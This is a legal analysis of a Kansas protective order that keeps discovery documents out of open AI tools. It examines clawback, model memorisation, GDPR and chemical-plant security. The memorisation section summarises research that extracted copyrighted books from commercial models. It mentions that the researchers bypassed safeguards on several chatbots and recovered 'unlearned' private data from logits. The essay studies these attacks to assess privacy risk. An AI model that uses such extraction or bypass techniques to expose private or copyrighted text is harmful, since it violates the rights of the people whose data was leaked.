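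The argument is also awkward because it supports giving parties extra protection so that they will do what they already have to do. If a party withholds documents it ought to produce, a court can order it to comply and punish it if it refuses. Still, deciding what is relevant takes judgment, and a cautious lawyer can withhold documents whose relevance is doubtful without anyone finding out.

Companies were probably more likely to react by over-stamping documents than by under-producing them. Under the first order, a worried company could keep a document out of open tools by stamping it confidential. Under the Kansas form, the lawyer who stamps a document certifies that it contains Confidential Information, but many cases are doubtful, and the other side has to spend time challenging them. More stamps would have left the plaintiffs with fewer documents they could publish. The amendment protects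 every document from open tools, so a company no longer has that reason to stamp. Preventing over-stamping seems a stronger argument for the amendment than preventing under-production, and it also serves the plaintiffs' interest in publicity.

### "In this particular case"

When Mitchell stated her conclusion, she tied it to the AI risks that the companies had identified "in this particular case". She named two circumstances: the documents come from companies in a critical infrastructure industry, and disclosing them may violate data privacy laws. She did not name under-production or clawback, although much of her analysis relied on clawback. Both would be concerns in almost any large lawsuit in which someone wants to use an open tool.

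Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, call it an important precedent. They accept that the companies' status as critical infrastructure may have influenced the result, but they think its main message, that well-drafted protective orders can limit the risks of AI, is "transferable to all cases". Berman and Copeland call the decision "groundbreaking" and see it as being about control, meaning whether the parties can get their information back, have it deleted at the end and keep it out of a public-facing system.

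Bloomberg Government takes a middle position. It describes the decision as "fact-driven" but thinks Mitchell regarded some risks as general, such as the difficulty of clawback and uncertainty about where the data is stored. Favro reads the ruling more narrowly. He expects judges to decide case by case, based on who the parties are and what information they are producing. For example, a manufacturer whose products fall under US export controls might qualify for a similar restriction.

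Favro's reading fits Mitchell's conclusion best. In an ordinary contract dispute between two retailers, a party seeking the same restriction could cite her points about clawback and under-production, but could not claim that she found them sufficient by themselves. It would also be relying on a clawback argument that the *Jeffries* plaintiffs never really contested.

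## Whether documents can be removed from an AI model

The companies claimed that it is "practically impossible" to claw back or delete a document after someone submits it to an open tool, but nobody tested this claim in court. It is mostly right if the document has been used in training, and mostly wrong otherwise. Even when a document can't be removed from a model, a stranger may be unable to extract it.

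Suppose Harcros produces a lawyer's email by mistake, and someone on the plaintiffs' side uploads it to a free chatbot along with a folder of other records. The email reaches another user through the model only if five things happen:

1. The provider stores the email in its logs.
2. The provider selects it for training.
3. Training on it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.
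4. The model memorises it, meaning that the weights encode the text closely enough to reproduce it.
5. Another user gets the model to reproduce it.

Deleting the email works at the first stage, and at the second stage if it is done before training begins. After that, the only sure remedy is to use a model trained without the email.

### Storage in the provider's logs

A chatbot provider normally stores an uploaded file on its servers with the conversation, and at this stage it can erase the file like any other. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the company's usual deletion schedule. A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the user's account immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for legal or security reasons.

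In 2025 a court order applied the legal exception to millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. The New York Times and other news outlets had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang wanted to know whether users' deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, and on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the order covered even "temporary" chats and the output of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI asked her to reconsider. She refused a few days later because, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains, she thought it too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

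The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered API customers, except those with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

On 9 October 2025 Wang approved a deal that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the earlier data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving output from accounts the parties had agreed on. Later that month OpenAI said it was still holding some user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could see it, and the company was not handing it to the Times or the court "at this time".

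A lawyer who uploaded the Harcros email to ChatGPT in June 2025 and deleted it the same day therefore could not have truthfully certified in July that it was gone. The preservation order covered most of OpenAI's API customers even though OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, so a tool can meet the *Jeffries* order's training condition and still fail its deletion condition.

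*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes two incidents that show why storing data should be distinguished from training a model on it. In 2023, private conversations with Google's Bard chatbot appeared in Google search results, which later reports traced to Bard's feature for sharing conversations. This was a storage problem that removing the pages could fix. Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot, was trained on messages from the KakaoTalk app, and critics alleged that it revealed addresses and bank details from them. If they were right, deleting the original messages would not have been enough to stop the chatbot from revealing those details.

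### Selection for training

Mitchell accepted that providers use submitted data "to continually develop and improve the tool". A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, although this wording suggests that a chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens. The provider trains a new version later on data it has collected and filtered. A chatbot may seem to remember an uploaded file because the software feeds the file, or saved notes about it, back into the model with each new message. The provider can delete the file and the notes from storage.

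The delay before training gives the provider time to remove the email. If the user has turned off training, the email should never be considered for it. But outsiders, including the user, cannot check whether the provider copied a chat into a training set before deleting it from the logs, or whether the provider deleted that copy too.

Clawback therefore has a good chance of working if Harcros notices its mistake within days. But parties often discover privilege mistakes much later, for example when the other side quotes the email in a deposition. By then the developer may already have trained a new model on it.

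### How training changes the weights

A training program has the model predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. It compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely, repeating this for billions or trillions of tokens. Each document shifts many weights that are also shaped by many other documents. An engineer cannot remove just the Harcros email by setting the weights it changed to zero, because the model also uses those weights for other tasks.

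Courts have begun to disagree about whether an AI model "contains" the works it was trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two decisions. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs in its training data. No American court has decided the question. Lemley is a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies in copyright cases, and Cooper is a Yale computer scientist. They expect American courts to find a copy only where the work can easily be extracted from the model.

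These are copyright cases, and a duty to delete discovery materials might be stricter. But if a provider had trained on the email, a judge who took the same approach would treat it as still in the model only if the model had memorised it.

### Why models memorise repeated text

Researchers distinguish memorisation, where a model's weights encode text from its training data, from extraction, where the model outputs that text. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual minimum for proving extraction as a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be coincidence, because a good model can generate a common phrase that was not in its training data.

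Models memorise only a small part of what they train on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. They gave it 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. It did so for 0.74% of the passages. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the figure rose to 7.54%, but about a quarter of that came from text the model could predict without having memorised it, since it also completed passages written after its training ended.

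Exact matching misses some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) used a different test of the same model on Wikipedia text and found that 1.42% of sequences were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed. Near-verbatim matches matter because a lawyer's email is just as damaging with two words changed.

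Repetition raises these numbers the most. Each time a passage appears in training, it adjusts the model's weights in the same direction, and the adjustments add up. A passage that appears once makes only a small adjustment, which later training on other text can undo. The model may therefore learn what lawyers' emails usually sound like without retaining the contents of an email that appeared only once.

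In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by inserting book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into training data between zero and 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer copies. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set. The final model did not memorise text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised text confined to the last quarter better than text spread throughout.

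*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) describes a similar experiment, in which a model with 3 billion weights was trained on book excerpts that each appeared between one and 128 times. With standard training, about 1% of the roughly 337,000 short passages tested from those excerpts had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reproduced word for word. The researchers concluded that memorisation needs more than trivial repetition.

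A model is therefore unlikely to memorise a privileged email that appears once in one upload. But discovery productions contain many duplicates, and the same email may appear at the bottom of twenty forwarded threads. Copies that differ slightly also add to memorisation. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier research in which near-duplicates added about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. A provider can reduce the risk by removing duplicates before training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained without that step produced ten times as much memorised text.

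The word-for-word figures may also understate the risk. The 37-word minimum is a standard of scientific proof, but a settlement figure or a diagnosis can leak in far fewer words. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on 16 copies of a biography could almost always supply missing personal details if the questioner already knew most of the rest. It did much worse when the questioner knew only the name. It could still supply details after training on paraphrases, so changing the wording does not remove the risk. On some test questions, even a single exposure raised the model's accuracy.

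These results are hard to apply to a commercial chatbot. Its developer probably trains on much more text, which reduces the influence of any one document, but the model is also larger, which makes it memorise more readily. If the developer uses chats mainly in the last rounds of training, the timing result suggests a higher risk. None of these experiments used documents that real users had uploaded.

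### Books recovered from open and commercial models

The most striking recoveries involve famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 tries.

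Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages sampled from the collection the books came from, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it could also produce a near-perfect copy of the book. Every model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Fame probably matters because well-known books, and quotations from them, appear in many places online.

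Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack, but these do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models. They supplied a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

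| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 before either would start. They used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the products by safety. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the attempt failed at the first step.

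These results show that commercial models can reproduce training text. They are much weaker evidence that a model would reproduce the Harcros email, which is not widely quoted or discussed online.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning, a round of further training on a small set of text. If a lawyer relied on that figure in a dispute like *Jeffries*, the other side could easily challenge it. It counts matches of only five words, and the researchers prompted the models with detailed summaries that could give away the wording. They also generated about a hundred times as much text as each book contains, which makes chance matches more likely. Cooper wrote a rebuttal because people planning copyright suits had started asking about the paper. He accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that some of the longer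 passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

### The chance of recovering a passage in repeated tries

A chatbot's answers vary, so someone who fails to get a passage on the first try can ask again. If each try has probability q of producing the passage, and the tries are independent, the probability of getting it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

The formula is one minus the chance that every try fails. If q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance that one try fails is 0.999, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of recovering the passage at least once is therefore about 63%. It would be about 10% with 100 tries and about 95% with 3,000. The value of q here is made up, and nobody has measured it for a document that a litigant uploaded.

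For most text, q is far smaller, because the model has to get every token right. If it has a 90% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens, it is about 0.003%.

Cooper and colleagues' work on first principles uses the same formula to separate memorised text from text that someone could realistically extract. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that 100,000 tries would almost certainly recover word for word. Some memorised passages in other books had a probability of around 10^−21 of being recovered on any one try. At a thousand tries a second, recovering one of those would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

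A stranger looking for the Harcros email faces two further problems. The stranger may not know how the email begins, while the researchers started from real text. The researchers could also check the output against the original. Without it, a stranger who gets 1,000 different versions of a lawyer's email from a chatbot, one of them genuine, has no obvious way to tell which is real. A former employee who remembers part of the email would have a better chance.

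### Machine unlearning

The only certain way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is far too expensive to do to a large commercial model for one email. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. A typical method trains the model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities.

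Removal is hard to prove because a model can stop producing a passage in answer to ordinary questions and still hold it in its weights. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering supposedly unlearned private information from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. The method required no further training or access to the model's internals. The paper also lists earlier work in which forgotten information came back after researchers compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely, or trained it on related text. Another group extracted deleted information from the model's internal activity.

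Most chatbot users cannot see logits, so that weakness matters more for models that people can download and run themselves. But it still means a provider cannot prove removal just by showing that its chatbot no longer repeats the email. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current methods are immature, and it lists guarantees of forgetting as an unsolved problem. In any case, a litigant cannot remove anything from someone else's model, so the provider would have to agree to do it.

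Providers can also use filters to block certain output. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and Gemini's safeguards sometimes stopped it from returning text until Ahmed and colleagues found a way to bypass them. A filter makes a leak less likely but leaves the memorised text in the model.

Deleting the email from the training set is more useful because it keeps the email out of the next model. The model already in use does not change, but the risk fades as the provider retires it. If the provider has released that model's weights for download, the risk remains because the provider cannot recall other people's copies.

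### How much of the court's premise holds

The premise holds for a document that a provider has already used for training. The *Jeffries* order requires a party to ensure deletion, and a lawyer cannot ensure a deletion that the provider itself cannot demonstrate, even if the model almost certainly never memorised the document. The companies therefore have a sound argument about control, and they did not need to show that anyone was likely to extract the email.

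A provider can still delete a document that is only in its logs. Mitchell called clawback impossible because providers use the data to improve their tools, and that has not happened yet with such a document. The provider might fail to delete it, or a court might forbid the deletion, as Wang did, but both can also happen with a closed tool that stores what its users submit.

Mitchell's worry about a public "centralized repository" also conflates the logs with the trained model. The logs are a repository, but they are not public. The public can use the trained model, but most individual documents leave nothing recoverable in it. Her description fits only text that a model has memorised and will reproduce, which in published tests is mainly text that appears many times in the training data.

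## Privacy law and critical infrastructure as grounds for the restriction

The difficulty of removing documents from a trained model is a concern in any lawsuit, but Mitchell also gave two grounds specific to this one, critical infrastructure and data privacy law. Both are decent reasons to keep some documents out of open tools, but much weaker reasons to extend the rule to documents not marked confidential.

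### Consent under the GDPR

The privacy argument is mostly about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The companies told the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas that it applies to two of them, Philips and Elementis. Mitchell quoted Article 4(11), which requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Because the companies' employees, contractors and correspondents had not consented, the plaintiffs' offer to redact some personal details did not appear to her to comply with the regulation.

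Article 4(11) defines consent but doesn't make it compulsory. Under Article 6 of the regulation, which the European Union (2016) adopted to govern almost any use of personal data, an organisation needs only one of six lawful bases:

1. The person has consented.
2. A contract with the person makes the use necessary.
3. The organisation has a legal obligation to use the data.
4. The use is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, as in a medical emergency.
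5. The organisation is carrying out a public task.
6. The organisation or someone else has a legitimate interest that makes the use necessary, and the person's own interests and rights do not override it.

A company defending a lawsuit would most naturally rely on legitimate interests. It has an obvious interest in defending itself, and an employee whose name appears on an email about tank maintenance usually has little to lose if the other side's lawyers read it. The company could not rely on legal obligation, even though a Kansas judge's discovery order is compulsory, because Article 6(3) requires the obligation to come from EU or member-state law.

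Consent is a poor fit for litigation. Article 7 lets people withdraw it at any time, so a hostile former employee could interrupt the document review.

Mitchell's point about consent would also rule out more than open tools. The employees never agreed to the use of a closed tool either, or to Philips giving their emails to the plaintiffs' lawyers, or to those lawyers posting the unstamped ones on a website. If the GDPR required consent, the companies could not produce the emails at all.

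### How much of the evidence the GDPR covers

The GDPR probably applies to only a small part of the discovery. Article 3 covers data processing connected with an organisation's establishment in the EU, and processing by outside organisations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American company's personnel files on Kansas workers would normally fall outside the GDPR, even if the company has a Dutch parent, and so would an American lawyer's review of those files for a Kansas lawsuit.

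The most likely exception is the Philips parent company's files in the Netherlands, which the plaintiffs may want to show how closely it controlled the plant. Elementis is a less clear case because its parent is British, and Britain has had its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The companies did not say that the GDPR applies to Harcros, which runs the plant today and presumably holds most of the recent records. The GDPR also does not protect people who have died, which may include some of those named in Philips's records, since Philips gave up control of the plant in 1981.

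Mitchell did not sort the documents in this way. The plaintiffs had complained that the companies filed no expert analysis of the GDPR, and she wrote only that uploads "may violate" the law.

### Sending documents from Europe to an American lawsuit

Where the GDPR does apply, Philips must meet two requirements before it sends a document to the United States. It needs a lawful basis under Article 6, and it must also satisfy separate rules on sending data outside the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, sets out this two-step test in its *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018).

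Those rules normally require either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or a safeguard such as a standard contract. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment is not enough by itself, so Philips cannot rely only on an American court order.

If neither of the normal routes is available, Article 49(1)(e) allows a transfer that is "necessary for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The Board says this may cover "formal pre-trial discovery procedures in civil litigation", but only if the data has a close and substantial connection to the claim and the transfers are occasional. A single production of documents for one lawsuit could qualify, but giving the other side standing access to a company database generally would not.

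This exception weakens Mitchell's reasoning because it lets Philips send documents to the plaintiffs without anyone's consent. But it does little to justify using an open tool. Proving a claim may require a lawyer to search the documents, but it doesn't require training a commercial chatbot on them.

The European Data Protection Board also recommends that a company first ask whether anonymised data would be enough, and then consider pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone else holds the key. The company should send identifiable data only after considering both options, and only the data that is relevant. The plaintiffs' redaction proposal was therefore closer to European practice than Mitchell acknowledged.

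Redacting some details may not be enough, because the European Union's definition of personal data includes anything that identifies a person indirectly. A 1995 inspection report that blames "the night supervisor" for a leaking valve could identify that supervisor to any former colleague, even without a name. Mitchell was probably right that the proposal fell short, though not because consent was lacking.

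### Open and closed tools under the GDPR

Using a closed tool also requires a lawful basis, because even in a secure system, storing or searching personal data counts as using it. Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use the data, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that limits the processor to the controller's instructions, requires security measures, and makes the processor delete or return the data when the service ends. These terms closely resemble the conditions in the *Jeffries* order.

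If Philips's lawyers load Dutch employees' emails into a closed review platform, the provider is a processor, and the company's legitimate interest in defending the lawsuit covers the provider's work. If they use an open tool instead, the provider also trains its own product on the emails. Because the provider chose that purpose itself, it is a controller for the training and needs its own lawful basis for using the data of people who don't know it has their emails. Article 5 of the GDPR also prohibits reusing personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected.

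That would have been a better argument for Mitchell's distinction between open and closed tools. It also gives Philips a practical reason to want the order. If a European regulator asks why the company sent its employees' emails to America, it can cite, as part of its answer, a court order that keeps the emails out of training data.

European law on this point may change. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) reports that their text would expressly let organisations rely on legitimate interests, without consent, to develop and operate AI systems. Many developers already do this, though its legality has been disputed. White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) adds that the member states kept the existing definition of personal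 data and proposed standards for pseudonymisation.

None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. If the text passes, the argument from consent will be even weaker. A developer relying on legitimate interests would presumably still have to weigh them against the interests of the people whose data is in the documents.

### US privacy law

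Mitchell also wrote that uploads may violate "U.S. data privacy laws", but she named no statute, either there or in her summary of the companies' argument. Favro accepts that all the companies are subject to such laws but does not identify any.

The omission matters because the United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. Its federal privacy laws cover particular kinds of organisation or data. The best known, the health privacy law HIPAA, mainly binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it would not normally apply to a chemical manufacturer's maintenance records. Many states have consumer privacy laws, but most of these exclude employee records (California's is the main exception), and they commonly let a business use data to defend legal claims. It may well be illegal for a lawyer to put some document in this case into a chatbot, but the memorandum does not specify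 which law that would break, so this part of the finding has little value as a precedent.

The most sensitive personal information in the lawsuit probably belongs to the plaintiffs, whose claims depend on their diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses. The amendment also binds the companies' lawyers, so it protects the plaintiffs' medical records. The plaintiffs would almost certainly have marked those records confidential anyway.

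### The chemical sector as critical infrastructure

The companies' second case-specific argument was that they belong to a sector the federal government considers vital to national security. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from the audit office of Congress, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including chemicals, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the work of protecting them.

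The designation applies to the whole sector, so it reveals little about any one plant and does not make a company's papers secret. The Department of Homeland Security counted about 45,000 facilities in 2023 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. CISA had classed only about 3,200 of them, or 7%, as high-risk, based mainly on the quantities and concentrations of dangerous chemicals on site. Mitchell did not discuss whether the Kansas City plant was among them. The designation fits Philips especially badly because Philips is an electronics group and has not controlled the plant for 45 years.

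In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks. It covers only companies that are in a critical sector and also meet a further definition, which CISA must write (Chemical Facility Security News, *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB*, 2026).

Some plant documents could nonetheless help an attacker, and the plaintiffs' neighbours would be among the people most at risk. Ethylene oxide is flammable and explosive as well as carcinogenic, so a record of how much the plant stores, and in which tanks, would help someone plan sabotage. A diagram of the network that controls the valves could help a hacker. According to GAO, federal inspectors at other chemical sites had found intrusion alarms that were incomplete or that nobody monitored, gaps in the control of mislabelled chemicals, and missing background checks. Publishing an internal audit that lists such faults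 would be dangerous until the company fixes them.

Most of the evidence in this case, such as a 1970 emissions log, would probably be of little use to a saboteur, though a current site plan might be. Under the Clean Air Act, the government cannot keep emissions data confidential when a company submits it.

### Federal protection for plant information

The government regulated security at high-risk plants through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) until Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. Each plant had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, including standards for perimeter security, access and computer systems, and CISA's inspectors checked whether the plant followed it. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* states that the agency can no longer inspect plants under the programme, require them to report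 their chemicals or make them carry out their plans. As of September 2026, GAO still described the programme as discontinued.

The CFATS rules also created a secrecy label, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, for security plans and similar papers. In an August 2026 letter that GAO reproduced, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that CISA no longer has the legal framework the programme operated under. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone could enforce the label now.

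Other federal laws leave most of the gap open:

- The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 has no expiry date. It restricts the release of security information that companies voluntarily give to the government, and its use in civil lawsuits. It does not stop an opponent from getting the company's own records through ordinary discovery.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections last only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. They have little to do with tank records that a company hands over in a lawsuit.
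- The 2022 law on cyberattacks is about reporting incidents, and its detailed rules were still awaiting White House clearance in early October 2026.

The lapse of CFATS helps the companies' argument. Without federal security inspections or a reliable federal label on a plant's security plan, a protective order may be the main legal limit on what an opponent does with the plan. Federal support has also shrunk. GAO found that CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and that the agency had cut back most on-site assessments. Mitchell mentioned none of this. These facts support protecting security plans, but not every document in the case.

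### Why sensitive documents would be unstamped

The first protective order already kept documents stamped "Confidential" out of open tools. The companies can stamp security plans, network diagrams, current chemical inventories and emails containing European employees' personal details. If the agreed categories were too narrow to include plant security, the companies could have asked Mitchell to add it. The amendment changed the AI rules only for documents the companies had left unstamped, by choice or by oversight.

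The stronger reason for the broader rule is that reviewers may forget to stamp a document confidential, which matters for plant security as well as for privilege. For example, a reviewer could easily miss a page of alarm codes at the back of a maintenance file.

The companies could also have argued that harmless documents become sensitive in combination. One delivery note is useless to an attacker, but five years of them show when the ethylene oxide arrives and how much the plant keeps. A language model is good at piecing together such information. Stamping does not prevent this well, because a reviewer judges each page separately and would have no reason to stamp any single note.

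The companies' concession that the plaintiffs may publish unstamped documents weakens both arguments. If five years of delivery notes are dangerous in combination, the companies also needed to limit their publication. It is hard to believe that the companies considered these documents a threat to national security when they agreed that the plaintiffs could send them to a newspaper.

### Where these grounds would recur

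Favro expects judges to decide case by case. He thinks critical infrastructure or export controls could justify a similar restriction if discovery concerns the party's business operations. He thinks organisations could also justify one by showing that they would face greater liability under privacy law if personal information reached an AI tool. The condition about business operations matters because the 16 critical infrastructure sectors include banking, health care, food, energy and communications. If belonging to one of them were enough, a large share of American companies could demand the *Jeffries* rule in every lawsuit, even a dispute over a cleaning contract.

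The infrastructure argument would be strongest in a lawsuit about a cyberattack on a water utility or an explosion at a working refinery. The parties would exchange thousands of current designs and security records, and failing to mark one as confidential could do serious harm. The argument would be weak in a claim over a chemical plant that closed in 1985, or in a pay dispute at one that is still open. Export controls may provide a firmer basis than either of Mitchell's grounds, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technical data can count as an illegal export. A company relying on them could name the rule that an upload might break.

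The GDPR argument could come up whenever a European company produces its employees' emails in an American court, as often happens in patent and competition cases. The company would do better to rely on the limits on reuse and transfer than on consent, and to show how many of the documents come from Europe. A car-crash claim between two Kansas residents would normally involve neither the GDPR nor critical infrastructure. The same is true of most suits against a local employer or landlord, although the medical and financial records in them can be just as private. A party in one of those cases would need a different argument to keep unstamped documents out of open AI tools.

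## Which AI products count as closed, and what they cost

Mitchell did not list approved products, so a lawyer who wants to follow the *Jeffries* order has to check a provider's terms against the order's conditions. Whether a product meets them depends on the type of account as well as the company. OpenAI offers the same chatbot through accounts that come with a promise not to train on the customer's documents and through accounts with a setting that allows such training. In late 2026, the two types of account can cost the same.

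The table compares the main types of product. It is based mostly on the terms from June to December 2026 of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Exceptions for legal duties and suspected misuse apply to almost every row except the last.

| Product | Trains on content? | How long the provider keeps it | Who at the provider may read it | Deletion | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot, training on | Yes | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; training copies can last years | Staff and contractors, including to improve models | User can delete chats, but not what a model has already learned | Free to $500 a month |
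| Consumer chatbot, training off | No | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support or legal matters | User can delete chats | Same |
| Business account | Not by default | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff in limited cases | User can delete chats | From $20 a month per person |
| API, standard terms | Not by default | Usually up to 30 days; stored files until deleted | Authorised staff in limited cases | Automatic, except for stored files | By amount of text |
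| API, zero data retention | Not by default | Not kept after the request, for eligible features | Nobody, apart from flagged images | Needed only for ineligible features | By amount of text, with the provider's approval |
| Legal review platform | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Usually by quotation |
| Open-weight model on the party's own machines | Only if the party trains it | No outside provider has it | Nobody | Under the party's control | Hardware, electricity and staff time |

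### Consumer chatbots

CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, a price-comparison page checked in October 2026, lists a free plan, Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and three Pro plans at $100 to $500. The more expensive plans offer more use and stronger models, but the training default is the same. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT is trained on people's conversations unless they opt out.

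With training on, a consumer account plainly fails the order's conditions. Turning it off still leaves problems with deletion and security.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, its usual 30-day deletion does not cover chats it has "de-identified" and separated from the user's account. Removing the lawyer's name from a chat may not remove the contents of a Harcros report pasted into it. ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file separately, so that deleting the conversation leaves the file in place. A lawyer could easily overlook that file at the end of a case.

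OpenAI also allows authorised staff and contractors to read consumer content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. Favro thinks a closed tool should prevent the provider's staff from reading submissions, so he would presumably not count a consumer account as closed.

Claude's consumer plans have similar terms, but Anthropic can keep data much longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says de-identified chats may be kept for up to five years if the user allows training. Turning that setting off later keeps old chats out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress or finished models. Anthropic also keeps data connected with feedback for five years, so a lawyer who clicks the thumbs-up button under a summary of an inspection report may leave some of the report's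 contents with the company long after deleting the chat.

Mitchell did not rule on consumer accounts with training turned off. Such an account does not quite fit the companies' description of an open tool, since they objected mainly to training, but it probably still does not meet the order's requirements. A party has to *ensure* security and deletion, and an individual setting that any member of the legal team can change is a poor way to do that.

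### The 2025 study of privacy policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents covering the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The paper used the policies in force in May 2025, plus Anthropic's announcement that August that it would switch from asking users' permission to letting them opt out.

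The evidence is weaker for some companies than that conclusion suggests. Amazon's written policies did not address training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface, and their summary table marks Amazon "Not Specified". The table also lists Google as offering a clear way to opt out, but according to the text it lacked one. The table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but according to the text every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Stanford researchers had this much trouble classifying the policies, so a lawyer cannot expect to settle the matter with a quick look at a privacy page.

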